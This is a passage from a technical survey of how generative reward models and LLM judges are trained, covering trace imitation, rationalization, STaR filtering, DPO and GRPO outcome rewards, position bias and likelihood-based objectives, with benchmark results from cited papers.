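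Neither loss contains a term for traces. Training may still shift the trace distribution, since the same parameters produce it, but neither loss directly rewards better reasoning. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the answer-only verifier did about as well as a conventional classifier or slightly better. The large gains came when the verifier also wrote traces.

### Copying traces from a stronger model

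Once each comparison has a trace $z$, the loss gains a second term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trace}}=-\log p_\theta(z\mid x,y)-\log p_\theta(v^*\mid x,y,z)$$

A trace of 300 tokens contributes 300 terms to this sum and the verdict contributes one, so most of the training signal is about how the writer phrases a critique. Let $q(z\mid x,y)$ be the writer's trace distribution. Averaged over $q$, the trace terms add up to the KL divergence from $q$ to the model's distribution, plus a constant. This divergence is large whenever the model gives low probability to something the writer often writes. Training therefore spreads the model's probability over the writer's whole range of traces, including arguments that a smaller model can start but not finish correctly.

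In *Critique-Out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner and colleagues (2024) combined imitation with a scalar head. The reward model learns to write critiques like those of a stronger model, and the scalar head uses both the response and the critique to produce a score. Accuracy on RewardBench was 4.65 points higher than that of a classic reward model for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 5.84 points higher for the 70-billion-parameter one. Ankner and colleagues also argue that a model can use a critique to weigh several people's preferences, whereas a classic model captures the average. RewardBench can't test this because it has one label per pair.

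People can write the traces too, but their critiques are scarce. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 60,000 comparisons in *EnGRICH*, of which only 12,000 had human critiques. Their method, which also learned from the other 48,000 comparisons, outperformed a baseline fine-tuned on those critiques.

Training a judge on a stronger model's reasoning traces doesn't guarantee that it will judge more accurately. Mahan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on GPT-4 traces that had reached the right verdict. Its accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons was 62.9%, down from 67.8% before this training.

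### Writing traces backwards from the label

In rationalization, the writer sees the label and writes a justification for it. Mahan and colleagues prompt the writer to explain why one response is better than the other. They then remove the label from the input and train with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{trace}}$, as if the model had reached the answer by reasoning. This gives every comparison a trace, including those the model would have judged wrongly.

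The drawback is that the writer conditions on the verdict and the trained model cannot. Call the writer's distribution $q(z\mid x,y,v)$, and let $P(v\mid x,y)$ be how often people give label $v$ to such a comparison. The best fit to the training data is then a mixture:

$$p_\theta(z\mid x,y)=\sum_v P(v\mid x,y)\,q(z\mid x,y,v)$$

Suppose people prefer response A 70% of the time. The model should then argue for A in 70% of its runs and for B in the other 30%. If each trace opens with its conclusion, the first few words determine the verdict before the model has examined anything, and the rest of the trace only justifies it. The marginal probability of A is 0.7, the same as an answer-only model would learn from the same labels. A trace can help only if it includes useful work before the conclusion, such as redoing a calculation or checking a response against the instructions.

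Rationalized traces also differ from samples from the Bayesian posterior $p(z\mid x,y,v)$. The posterior reweights traces that the model already writes without seeing the answer, whereas a prompt that contains the answer can produce arguments that the model would almost never write on its own.

Mahan and colleagues' results fit this worry. Over three rounds of training on rationalized traces, accuracy on UltraFeedback held steady at 73.1%, 73.6% and 73.2%, while accuracy on RewardBench fell from 75.8% to 71.9% and then 69.5%. When they trained on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, coding and logic, in-distribution accuracy rose from 85.1% to 90.8% while RewardBench accuracy fell from 68.6% to 58.2%. Label-first traces may not be the only cause, because the rationalization runs used a learning rate 20 times that of the other models in the comparison, which alone could have damaged general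 ability.

Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 1.0 Pro to write training traces, giving it the problem, the solution to be checked and a reference solution with the correct final answer. Gemini could compare the two solutions line by line, so its traces tended to locate the actual error. The team discarded traces that reached the wrong verdict, then trained smaller Gemma models on the rest without showing them the reference solution. In one test problem, two streaming services cost $10 each before a 20% discount, but the solution charged $10 for both together. A conventional verifier scored this solution 0.999. The verifier trained to write traces calculated that the bundle should cost $16 and scored the solution 0.0015.

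The largest verifier, with 9 billion parameters, was trained only on grade-school problems. When it chose among Gemini's solutions, the share of grade-school problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%, and the share of competition problems from 28% to 44.6%. Its advantage over a conventional verifier grew with difficulty, from 0.5 points on elementary mathematics to 3.5 on abstract algebra. These results use scores averaged over 32 traces per solution. The trained verifiers also beat Gemini 1.0 Pro as a judge, although Gemini had written their training traces, probably because the reference solutions added information to those traces that Gemini lacks when it judges alone. This approach doesn't carry over to open-ended tasks, such as choosing between two poems, because they have no reference solution.

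### Filtering the model's own traces

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trains a model on its own reasoning traces. The model writes a trace and an answer for each question, a program keeps the attempts with correct answers, and the model is fine-tuned on those. The improved model then repeats the process. This filtering would exclude questions the model got wrong, so for those *STaR* uses rationalization, in which the model is given the correct answer and writes a trace that leads to it. On a commonsense test with five choices per question, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, scored 60.0% after training on answers alone, 68.8% with filtered traces and 72.5% with rationalized traces added.

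For a reward model, the loop keeps judgments whose verdict matches the label. The traces it keeps follow the posterior $p(z\mid x,y,v^*)$, so training moves the model's distribution over traces towards that posterior. In the tides example, the share of traces that check facts rises from 50% to 71%, while the share that consider only readability falls from 30% to 10%. If each kind of trace leads to verdict A as often as before, the marginal probability of A rises from 0.63 to 0.78 after one round and to 0.84 after a second.

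With only two possible verdicts, many flawed traces pass the filter. A trace unrelated to the question passes half the time, compared with a fifth of the time when there are five possible answers and almost never when the answer is a long number. Zelikman and colleagues call yes-or-no decisions a weak point of the method for this reason, and Li and colleagues describe the same problem in reward models four years later. In the STaR experiments, sampling with more randomness made results worse because it produced more correct answers with incorrect reasoning.

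Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, relied less on single lucky verdicts. Their method, Critic-RM, has a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model write ten critiques of each response, each with a score from 1 to 10. It keeps a preference pair only if the preferred response has the higher average score. The same model then rates the critiques and keeps the best two, or merges them into summaries. Training combines critique writing with a Bradley-Terry loss on a scalar head that reads both the response and the critique:

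$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda(t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}}+(1-\lambda(t))\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ stays at 1 for the first pass through the data and falls to 0.1 during the second. The team chose this schedule because critique writing benefits from repeated passes, while scalar heads overfit. On RewardBench, Critic-RM reached 90.5% with rated critiques and 89.6% with summaries. A plain scalar model trained on the same pairs scored 86.4%, and the team's reimplementation of Critique-out-Loud scored 87.6%. Removing the filter lowered accuracy, especially on hard chat questions. However, the filter discards the pairs that the model misjudges, which may be the most useful ones for training.

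### Right traces against wrong ones

Mahan and colleagues put the failed judgments to use. They pair a judgment that matches the label, $(z^+,v^+)$, with one that doesn't, $(z^-,v^-)$, and apply DPO as if each judgment were a response:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(z^+,v^+\mid x,y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(z^+,v^+\mid x,y)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(z^-,v^-\mid x,y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(z^-,v^-\mid x,y)}\right)$$

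Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training. Fine-tuning on filtered traces raises the probability of everything in them, including stock phrases that appear just as often in wrong judgments. With DPO, much of what the two traces share cancels, so the training signal comes mostly from where they differ. But the loss depends only on the gap between its two terms, so both traces can become less likely as long as the wrong one's probability falls further.

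Their 2024 comparison tested most of these recipes. Every model started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model and was trained on UltraFeedback, which has 61,000 pairs. For the STaR versions, the team split the data into three parts and had the latest model write new judgments for each part in turn. The generative models decided each verdict by majority vote over 32 samples. The team tested the models on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, which resemble the training data, and on RewardBench, which measures how well a model handles unfamiliar comparisons.

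| Training | UltraFeedback | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| None, but writes traces | 67.8% | 77.8% |
| Bradley-Terry scalar model | 73–74% | Below 78.9% |
| Verdict only | 73–74% | 78.9% |
| Rationalized traces | 73.2% | 69.5% |
| STaR with fine-tuning | 67.4% | 77.1% |
| STaR with DPO | 73.9% | 81.9% |

STaR with fine-tuning barely changed the model's performance. The DPO model matched the scalar model on familiar data and beat every other recipe on RewardBench. (The appendix gives slightly different figures for the DPO model, 73.6% and 82.6%.) However, its lead over the verdict-only model depends heavily on voting. With a single sample, the DPO model scored 79.2% on RewardBench, barely above the verdict-only model's 78.9%, despite generating a full trace.

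Traces mattered more on reasoning tasks. After training on UltraInteract, the scalar and verdict-only models reached about 94% on held-out pairs, and the DPO model reached 90.2%. But on RewardBench's reasoning questions, the DPO model scored 87.2%, ahead of the untrained judge at 76.6% and the verdict-only model at 70.8%, while the Bradley-Terry model did worse than chance. Filtered fine-tuning also worked better on UltraInteract than on UltraFeedback, raising accuracy on held-out pairs from 68.8% to 80.1%.

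### Using responses without labels

Labels are expensive, but a language model can produce pairs of responses in any quantity. GRAM uses such pairs in a first stage of training, in which the model learns to write two responses to a prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}=-\log p_\theta(y_1,y_2\mid x)$$

GRAM's second stage uses the smoothed verdict loss, so the model never writes a trace. The first stage is meant to teach the model what answers to a prompt look like and how they vary, so that it needs fewer labels to learn which ones people prefer.

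Wang, Gan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 400,000 pairs in each stage. It scored 85.1% on RewardBench, compared with 80.0% for a verdict-only model and 74.1% for a scalar model trained on the same labels. Smoothing alone raised the verdict-only model to 80.7%, so most of the gain depended on the first stage. The three models were much closer on held-out pairs from the training dataset, where the full model scored 70.4%, the verdict-only model 66.8% and the scalar model 69.3%.

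The "unlabeled" pairs came from a labeled dataset with the labels hidden, so they closely resembled the second-stage data. A further experiment tested how much this resemblance matters, using 5,000 labeled comparisons of summaries. A model without the first stage reached 56.5%. Pre-training on general data with all summaries removed raised this to 67.4%, and pre-training on summaries alone raised it to 74.7%. The unrelated data thus gave more than half the improvement that the summaries did.

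Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, add traces through a form of rationalization. They first train a separate 14-billion-parameter model to turn a comparison and its label into a justification, using 40,500 examples with human-written feedback. This "preference-proving" model then writes several justifications for each of a million labeled comparisons. To choose among them, the team computes

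$$\text{score}(z)=-\frac{\log p(z\mid x,y,v)}{\log p(z)}$$

and keeps the highest. A justification with log-probability −60 in context and −200 on its own scores −0.3. A vaguer one with −60 and −80 scores −0.75, because it would be almost as likely to appear anywhere. The rule thus favours reasons that are specific to the comparison.

The reward model learns from these examples and then labels new data. In each of three rounds, it judges half a million unlabeled pairs from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. The team takes a majority vote over several runs and drops uncertain verdicts. The preference-proving model then writes the traces, and the reward model trains again on the enlarged dataset. Finally, the reward model trains on the human-written feedback.

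With an 8-billion-parameter base, GRAM-R² scored 85.7% on RM-Bench and 81.0% on JudgeBench. A generative model trained on the same labels scored 79.2% and 76.9%, and a scalar model scored 76.0% and 74.4%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the unlabeled data, because GRAM-R² also had traces from a larger model. But it shows that a model trained on rationalized traces can do well on unfamiliar tests, unlike in Mahan and colleagues' experiments. The form of the traces may partly explain this. The preference-proving model starts from the conclusion, but the team converts its output so that the reward model assesses each response before naming a winner. The training data also came from many more sources, which makes the tests less unfamiliar.

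### Why stored traces go out of date

During fine-tuning, the model predicts each token of a stored trace from the trace's earlier tokens, but in use it continues from tokens it generated itself. If it misreads a response early in a trace, and the stored traces contain no such mistake, no training example shows how to recover. Mahan and colleagues suspect that a mismatch of this sort explains the poor results of rationalized traces on RewardBench.

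A model's own traces also age as training changes it. Zelikman and colleagues note that filtering approximates the gradient of expected accuracy, which for a judge is

$$\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(v^*\mid x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{(z,v)\sim p_\theta}\big[\mathbf{1}\{v=v^*\}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z,v\mid x,y)\big]$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{v=v^*\}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. The expectation is over judgments from the current model. A trace from an earlier version should count in proportion to how much more or less likely it has become, and ordinary fine-tuning omits that correction. The correction can be large because it multiplies across tokens. If an update raises the probability of every token by 1%, a 300-token trace becomes about 20 times as likely. DPO pairs age in a further way: the rejected trace may show a mistake the model has stopped making, while its new mistakes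 appear nowhere in the data.

Ankner and colleagues found that training on the model's own critiques was essential both for accuracy on preference pairs and for picking the best of several responses. Mahan and colleagues also saw gains when a model that began with GPT-4 traces switched to writing its own. Over two further rounds, its accuracy rose from 62.9% to 71.7% on UltraFeedback and from 69.6% to 78.3% on RewardBench. A model that used GPT-4 traces throughout stayed at 62.6% and 70.5%.

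Fresh traces don't always help. When the first round of traces came from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, two rounds of self-written traces lowered RewardBench accuracy from 77.1% to 63.4%, while UltraFeedback accuracy barely changed. If a model has learned a pattern that works only on its training data, its new traces will contain that pattern too, and a filter that checks verdicts on the same data won't remove it. Shorter rounds make the traces less stale but don't fix this overfitting. If the rounds are shortened until the model writes new traces before every update, the method becomes reinforcement learning.

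## Reinforcement learning on whether the verdict is right

In reinforcement learning, the reward model generates new traces for every update, and the preference label is used only to score its verdicts. The reward is typically 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. This is an outcome reward because it doesn't depend on the trace. Training still changes the traces, because those that tend to end in correct verdicts receive higher rewards on average.

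### One training step

The reward model now plays the part of a policy. Its input is a comparison, its output is a judgment, and a program supplies the reward. For each labeled pair, training goes as follows:

1. Sample $G$ judgments $(z_i,v_i)$ of the pair from the current model.
2. Set the reward $r_i$ to 1 if the verdict $v_i$ matches the label and to 0 otherwise.
3. Standardise the rewards within the group, as GRPO does, to get each judgment's advantage $A_i$.
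4. Update the model with those advantages.
5. Swap the two responses, change the label to match, and repeat.

In the version of GRPO used by Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, the update maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $T_i$ is the number of tokens in judgment $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of token $t$ divided by its probability when the model wrote it. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the incentive to raise a token's probability ends once the token is 20% more likely than before. Every token in a judgment has the same advantage, whether it belongs to the step that found an error or to a stock opening phrase.

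Suppose six of eight judgments are right. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.75\times0.25}=0.433$, so each right judgment has an advantage of $0.25/0.433=+0.58$ and each wrong one $-0.75/0.433=-1.73$. The six positive advantages sum to +3.46 and the two negative ones to −3.46. Rewards of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 give the same advantages, because they double both the distances from the mean and the standard deviation. Some implementations divide by $G-1=7$ instead of $G=8$ in the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +0.54 and −1.62.

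| Right verdicts out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

If the model judges a pair right all eight times, or wrong all eight times, it learns nothing from that pair because every reward equals the mean. These unanimous groups become common as the model improves. If the model is right 75% of the time on a pair, 10% of its groups are unanimous, and at 95% the figure is 66%. Developers therefore often remove easy pairs in advance.

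If a label is wrong, and seven judgments name the better response while one agrees with the label, that one gets an advantage of +2.65 (see the table), the largest possible in a group of eight.

### Accuracy instead of likelihood

Averaged over samples, the reward for a pair is the marginal probability of the correct verdict, $\bar p=p_\theta(v^*\mid x,y)$. Outcome training therefore maximises expected accuracy, while Bradley-Terry training and supervised training on verdicts maximise the log-likelihood of the labels:

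$$J_{\text{accuracy}}=\mathbb{E}[\bar p\,],\qquad J_{\text{likelihood}}=\mathbb{E}[\log\bar p\,]$$

Expected accuracy and expected log-likelihood have different optima when people disagree. Suppose that, over many similar comparisons, people prefer the more detailed response 70% of the time, and the model picks it with probability $p$. Expected accuracy is $0.7p+0.3(1-p)=0.3+0.4p$, which is highest at $p=1$. Expected log-likelihood is $0.7\log p+0.3\log(1-p)$, which is highest at $p=0.7$. The outcome reward therefore favours a model that always picks the majority's choice, and the marginal verdict distribution no longer reflects the 30% of people who disagree. Training for accuracy also doesn't guarantee higher accuracy on new pairs, where the resulting model can be less accurate than a Bradley-Terry model.

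The KL penalty does little to prevent the overconfidence. With rewards of +1 and −1, choosing the detailed response earns 0.4 on average and choosing the other earns −0.4. Under RM-R1's coefficient of $\beta=0.001$, the exact optimum would shift the log-odds by $0.8/0.001=800$, though in practice training ends long before reaching it.

The objectives also weight pairs differently. The gradient of $\log\bar p$ is the gradient of $\bar p$ divided by $\bar p$, so a pair that the model gets right 5% of the time has weight 20 under likelihood and weight 1 under plain accuracy. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the accuracy weight to $1/\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)}$ when groups are large, which is 4.6 at both 5% and 95%. The optimum in the example stays at $p=1$.

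### Both orders of the same pair

Step 5 is meant to counter position bias, but it can fail. A judge that always picks the first response is right every time in one order and wrong every time in the other. All the runs in each group then get the same reward, so all the advantages are zero. Learning can start only from the rare runs in which the judge picks the second response.

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) put both orders into the same training batch and tested a stricter reward, which is 1 only if the model is right in both. In the tides example, the model chose the correct explanation with probability 0.63 when it came first and 0.45 when it came second, so the ordinary reward averages 0.54. If the runs are independent, the stricter reward averages $0.63\times0.45=0.28$ and rises faster than the ordinary reward when accuracy in the weaker order improves.

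They also trained a pointwise version on the same pairs. It scores each response separately, from 0 to 10, and both judgments earn a reward of 1 if the preferred response has the higher score. The table gives the results on PPE Correctness for models with 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Accuracy in each order | Right in both orders | Changed verdicts or ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random order per pair | 58.3%, 57.6% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
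| Both orders | 59.2%, 58.4% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Reward only if right in both | 58.4%, 58.2% | 43.9% | 28.7% |
| Pointwise | | 53.8% | 9.4% |

Showing the model both orders barely reduced its inconsistency on this test; changing the reward did more. The comparison favours the pointwise model, which looks far better still, because a pairwise judge has to be right twice and a pointwise judge only once. Scoring responses separately removed the order problem but did not make the judge better at telling correct responses from incorrect ones. Counting half of the pointwise ties as correct gives 58.5%, about the same as the pairwise models in a single order. At 70 billion parameters, the same calculation gives 71.9%, against 72.9% and 72.3% for the pairwise model.

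### Four models from 2025

Two other models appeared in the same month as RM-R1 and J1. *Reward Reasoning Model* (Guo, Chi and colleagues, 2025) used no example traces, but it started from models that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. *Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) began with a warm-up of supervised training on traces that a reasoning model had written. It sampled ten traces per pair and kept the longest one with the right verdict. This produced more accurate models than keeping the shortest, but their judgments were longer.

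RM-R1 also has a warm-up, which uses traces written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About a quarter of these were wrong, and OpenAI's o3 wrote corrections for them after seeing the right answer. RM-R1 is prompted to first classify each task as chat or reasoning. For a chat task, it writes weighted criteria and applies them to the responses. For a reasoning task, it solves the problem itself before it evaluates the responses.

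The RM-R1 scores in the table are for the versions built on ordinary chat models. The Reward Reasoning Model's RM-Bench scores come from tests in *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026).

| | RM-R1 | Reward Reasoning Model | J1 | Think-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up traces | 8,700 | None | None | 6,000 |
| Pairs for reinforcement learning | 64,000 | Up to 420,000 | 22,000, all synthetic | 6,000 |
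| Format | Pairwise | Pairwise | Pairwise, plus a pointwise version | Pairwise |
| Reward for right / wrong | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| RewardBench, 7–8 billion parameters | 85.2% | 82.2% | 85.7% | 86.4% |
| RM-Bench, 7–8 billion parameters | 70.2% | 70.8% | 73.4% | 75.1% |
| RewardBench, largest model | 91.4% (32 billion) | 91.2% (32 billion) | 93.3% (70 billion) | |
| RM-Bench, largest model | 79.1% (32 billion) | 82.8% (32 billion) | 82.7% (70 billion) | |

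Think-RM also has a graded version, in which the verdict includes how much better one response is than the other. A verdict that favors the right response but misjudges how much better it is receives a reward of 0.5.

The base models and data differ too much for these scores to rank the methods, so the controlled comparisons within each paper are more useful. J1 has the cleanest test of fresh traces, because an earlier model, EvalPlanner, was trained on the same preference pairs with two rounds of DPO. At 8 billion parameters, J1 scored 73.4% on RM-Bench and 42.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 68.1% and 30.2% for EvalPlanner. At 70 billion, J1's leads shrank to 0.6 and 3.4 points, and EvalPlanner was slightly ahead on RewardBench, so fresh traces seem to matter most for weaker models.

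To measure how much the trace helps, Guo and colleagues trained an answer-only model from the same base model on the same data. At 32 billion parameters, the trace-writing model scored 91.2% on RewardBench overall, compared with 90.4% for the answer-only model. It led by 7.4 points on reasoning questions but trailed by 4.0 on hard chat questions, so for some chat comparisons, generating thousands of extra tokens either did not help or reduced accuracy.

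The relative contributions of reinforcement learning and the warm-up depend on the test. In Chen and colleagues' ablation on RewardBench, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 85.8% without training and 89.5% after reinforcement learning alone. Adding written criteria and task classification raised the score to 90.8%, and adding the warm-up raised it to 91.4%. The paper calls reinforcement learning alone insufficient, but that step accounted for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained. Across three benchmarks, the warm-up alone averaged 79.2% and the full method 81.2%, while a model trained on all the data to give only the answer averaged 77.4%.

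Hong and colleagues' results are more mixed. Reinforcement learning raised Think-RM's accuracy from 74.9% to 81.5% on comparisons like those in its training data, but left it at about 75% on RM-Bench. The average judgment on RM-Bench did get shorter, falling from 3,229 tokens to 1,799. Think-RM's lead there over a Bradley-Terry model, which scored 68.3%, came entirely from the warm-up. A model trained on short human-written explanations scored 81.0% on the comparisons resembling the training data, using about a tenth of Think-RM's tokens, but only 67.8% on RM-Bench.

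Chen and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning helps because it discourages shortcuts. Filtered example traces mostly cover cases in which a simple rule, such as "the longer answer is better", gives the right verdict. If the rule fails on 1% of the filtered examples and 10% of all comparisons, abandoning it gains one percentage point on the examples and ten under reinforcement learning on all comparisons. The argument is sound, but the benefit it describes comes from removing the filter, since supervised training on all the comparisons would also expose the rule's failures if suitable traces existed for them.

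Reinforcement learning can't expose a shortcut that works on the whole dataset. Chen and colleagues found a shortcut in one source of the public preference data they used. Every rejected response in that source contained a marker that opens a chat turn, and no preferred response did, so a judge could have earned full reward there by looking for the marker. Chen and colleagues removed the source, which made up about 30% of the dataset.

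One example from the RM-R1 paper shows both the promise of the method and its limits. Asked to compare two answers about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, a model trained without a warm-up chose the longer list. RM-R1 gave accuracy the largest weight and correctly chose the other answer, partly because the longer list included vision loss, which it classed as atypical. That reason was wrong, since the disease can damage the retina and cause vision loss. An outcome reward still gives full reward in this case because it depends only on the verdict.

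### Variants from 2026

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the label with one derived from the model's own votes. The model judges each pair of responses eight times, and each judgment counts as +1 if it favours response A and −1 if it favours response B. The method adds the average of these votes to the average of the labels that the model assigned to the same pair in earlier rounds, and the sign of the total is the new label. Suppose five of the eight judgments favour A, an average of +0.25, but three of the four earlier labels favoured B, an average of −0.5. The total is −0.25, so the label is B, and the three judgments that favoured B earn the reward. If the total is zero, no judgment earns a reward. Judgments that match the label earn a further 0.1 if their critiques are among those that most resemble the others in the group.

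The method raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average over five benchmarks from 70.9% to 73.5%, compared with 72.5% for training on human labels. The bonus for similar critiques accounted for the whole lead over human labels, since the voted labels alone gave 72.2%. Without the memory of earlier rounds, the model scored 70.4%, slightly worse than with no training, presumably because it reinforced its own temporary mistakes. Liang and colleagues still used labels to remove pairs that the model already judged correctly in all eight samples, so the method is not entirely label-free.

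CE-RM keeps the labels but judges one response at a time. To hold all responses to the same standard, it writes its criteria from the prompt alone and reuses them for each response. Hu and colleagues first tried this with Qwen3-Max, without training it further. Its accuracy on RM-Bench was 79.8% without explicit criteria, 81.5% with separate criteria for each response and 83.0% with shared ones.

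In training, the model writes four sets of criteria per prompt and uses each set to score both responses twice. Suppose that under one set the preferred response scores 7 and 8, and the rejected one 6 and 7.5. The preferred response wins three of the four comparisons, so the criteria get a reward of 0.75. The evaluation that gave 7 gets 0.5 because it beats one of the two rejected scores, and the evaluation that gave 8 gets 1. The pairwise label therefore produces graded rewards for pointwise judgments. GRPO standardises these rewards separately for the criteria, the evaluations of the preferred response and the evaluations of the rejected response.

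After a warm-up on 2,200 examples and reinforcement learning on 5,700 pairs, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 89.0% on RewardBench and 79.8% on RM-Bench. Its RM-Bench score is higher than that of every 7- and 8-billion-parameter model in the table. Using more sets of criteria helped more than evaluating each set more times. Four sets with two evaluations each averaged 77.4% over five benchmarks, while two sets with four evaluations each averaged 74.4%.

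Stories are a harder case because no program can check which of two is better. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, collected more than 4,000 comparisons from professional screenwriters. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each pair in both orders. It agreed with the screenwriters both times on roughly 1,400 pairs, and the warm-up used its traces from those pairs. Reinforcement learning used the pairs it got wrong, along with synthetic pairs on which several strong models agreed.

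The 32-billion-parameter model agreed with screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 new comparisons, and reinforcement learning accounted for 5.2 points of that score. A Bradley-Terry model of the same size agreed on 54.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 60.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 on 62.0%. With 500 pairs, the sampling error is about two points either way, so the 14-point lead over Bradley-Terry is too large to be sampling error. But Bradley-Terry is a weak baseline here, since 54.1% is hardly better than guessing, and the generative model also learned from Gemini's traces.

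This model weights rewards by confidence, which it measures by how random its token choices were. Confident errors and unsure successes get a weight of 1.5, and confident successes get 0.5. A unanimous group can therefore still produce an update. If all eight verdicts are right, four confident and four unsure, the confident ones get a reward of 0.5 and the unsure ones get 1.5. The method subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantages are −0.5 and +0.5, and the confident judgments become less likely despite being correct.

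### Failures and how they appear in the logs

Format errors are the easiest failure to spot because the program that extracts verdicts can count the outputs it cannot read. They are common early in training without a warm-up. If the reward adds a point for correct format, as in Chen and colleagues' runs without a warm-up, the total reward can rise while judgment stays the same, so the two parts need to be plotted separately. ConsistRM instead gives unreadable outputs a reward of −5, compared with +1 for right verdicts and −1 for wrong ones. In a group with six right verdicts, one wrong and one unreadable, the mean reward is 0 and the standard deviation is 2. The advantage is +0.5 for each right verdict, −0.5 for the wrong one and −2.5 for the unreadable output. If both failures received −1, the wrong verdict's advantage would be −1.73, more than three times as large. Once a model follows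 the format, a format reward adds little. Chen and colleagues saw no significant difference after the warm-up, and Whitehouse and colleagues saw small changes in both directions.

Average accuracy does not reveal position bias. J1's accuracy was nearly equal in the two orders, but more than a third of its verdicts changed when the responses were swapped. Position bias is easier to see in plots of the share of verdicts that favor the first response and the share of pairs whose verdict changes with the order. In Liang and colleagues' tests, ordinary outcome training raised accuracy by just 1.4 points when a pair counted as correct only if the verdict was right in both orders.

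When a model collapses to one style of trace, the samples in a group start to look alike. Token entropy (how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens) falls, and the share of unanimous groups rises. That share can also rise because the model has mastered its data, so accuracy on held-out pairs is needed to distinguish the two causes. Rewarding confidence makes the collapse worse. When Liang and colleagues replaced their critique bonus with a reward for confident tokens, average accuracy on two benchmarks fell from 68.2% to about 65.4%, and they reported more uniform outputs.

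Overlong traces show up first in the average length and then in the share of judgments that hit the token limit. A judgment cut off before its verdict counts as an error, so hitting the limit can look like a format failure. Outcome training made traces much longer in Liang and colleagues' experiments, where nothing in the reward limited length. The division by $T_i$ in the GRPO formula may contribute, because it spreads the penalty for a wrong judgment over more tokens when the judgment is long. Longer traces aren't always worse, though, since RM-R1 became more accurate as its token limit rose from 512 to 8,192. In its run with a warm-up, traces first shortened and then grew while the reward climbed steadily. Without a warm-up, length also grew, but the reward dropped sharply near the end.

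Small differences in accuracy between reward designs are also suspect. Whitehouse and colleagues report that adding a negative reward for wrong verdicts lowered J1's accuracy from 73.4% to 70.8% on RM-Bench and raised it from 42.0% to 44.9% on JudgeBench. If their GRPO divides by the standard deviation, as is usual, rewards of 1 and 0 give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and −1, so these differences are probably variation between training runs.

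## Training through the preference likelihood, with the trace as a hidden variable

Training can also maximise the likelihood of the human labels instead of expected accuracy. For a model that reasons first, the probability of a label is the marginal, an average over traces:

$$\log p_\theta(v^*\mid x,y)=\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\theta(z\mid x,y)}\big[p_\theta(v^*\mid x,y,z)\big]$$

The objective is the logarithm of an average over traces, which makes it awkward to optimise from a few samples. One can estimate its gradient directly, or move the logarithm inside the average and optimise the resulting lower bound instead.

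### The gradient of an average over traces

Write $\bar p$ for the marginal probability of the correct verdict. The gradient of $\log\bar p$ is $\nabla\bar p/\bar p$, and differentiating the average gives

$$\nabla_\theta\log\bar p=\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\frac{p_\theta(v^*\mid x,y,z)}{\bar p}\Big(\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z\mid x,y)+\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(v^*\mid x,y,z)\Big)\right]$$

The first gradient in the brackets changes which traces the model generates, and the second changes its verdict given a trace. The fraction is the weight on each trace. In the tides example, the correct verdict has a marginal probability of 0.63, so a trace that checks the facts has a weight of $0.9/0.63=1.43$, a trace that weighs both qualities has 0.95, and a trace about readability has 0.32.

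These factors turn the model's distribution over traces into the posterior $p(z\mid x,y,v^*)$, which filtering by verdict also targets. Filtering keeps or drops each sampled judgment, while the likelihood gradient uses traces from the current model and weights each one by how probable it makes the label.

The denominator $\bar p$ is also an average over traces, so developers have to estimate it from the same samples. The estimated gradient approaches the true one as the number of samples grows, but it is biased when there are few. With a single sample, the estimated fraction is always 1, so the model can't learn which traces are better.

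### Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization

Feng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning for Generative Preference Modeling*, applied this idea to a pointwise judge and later renamed the method Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization (BTPO). Their judge measures a response's strength by its average probability, over traces, of answering "Yes" when asked whether the response is good. With $\bar p^+$ for the preferred response and $\bar p^-$ for the rejected one, the probability of the human choice and the loss are

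$$P=\frac{\bar p^+}{\bar p^++\bar p^-},\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log P=-\log\bar p^++\log(\bar p^++\bar p^-)$$

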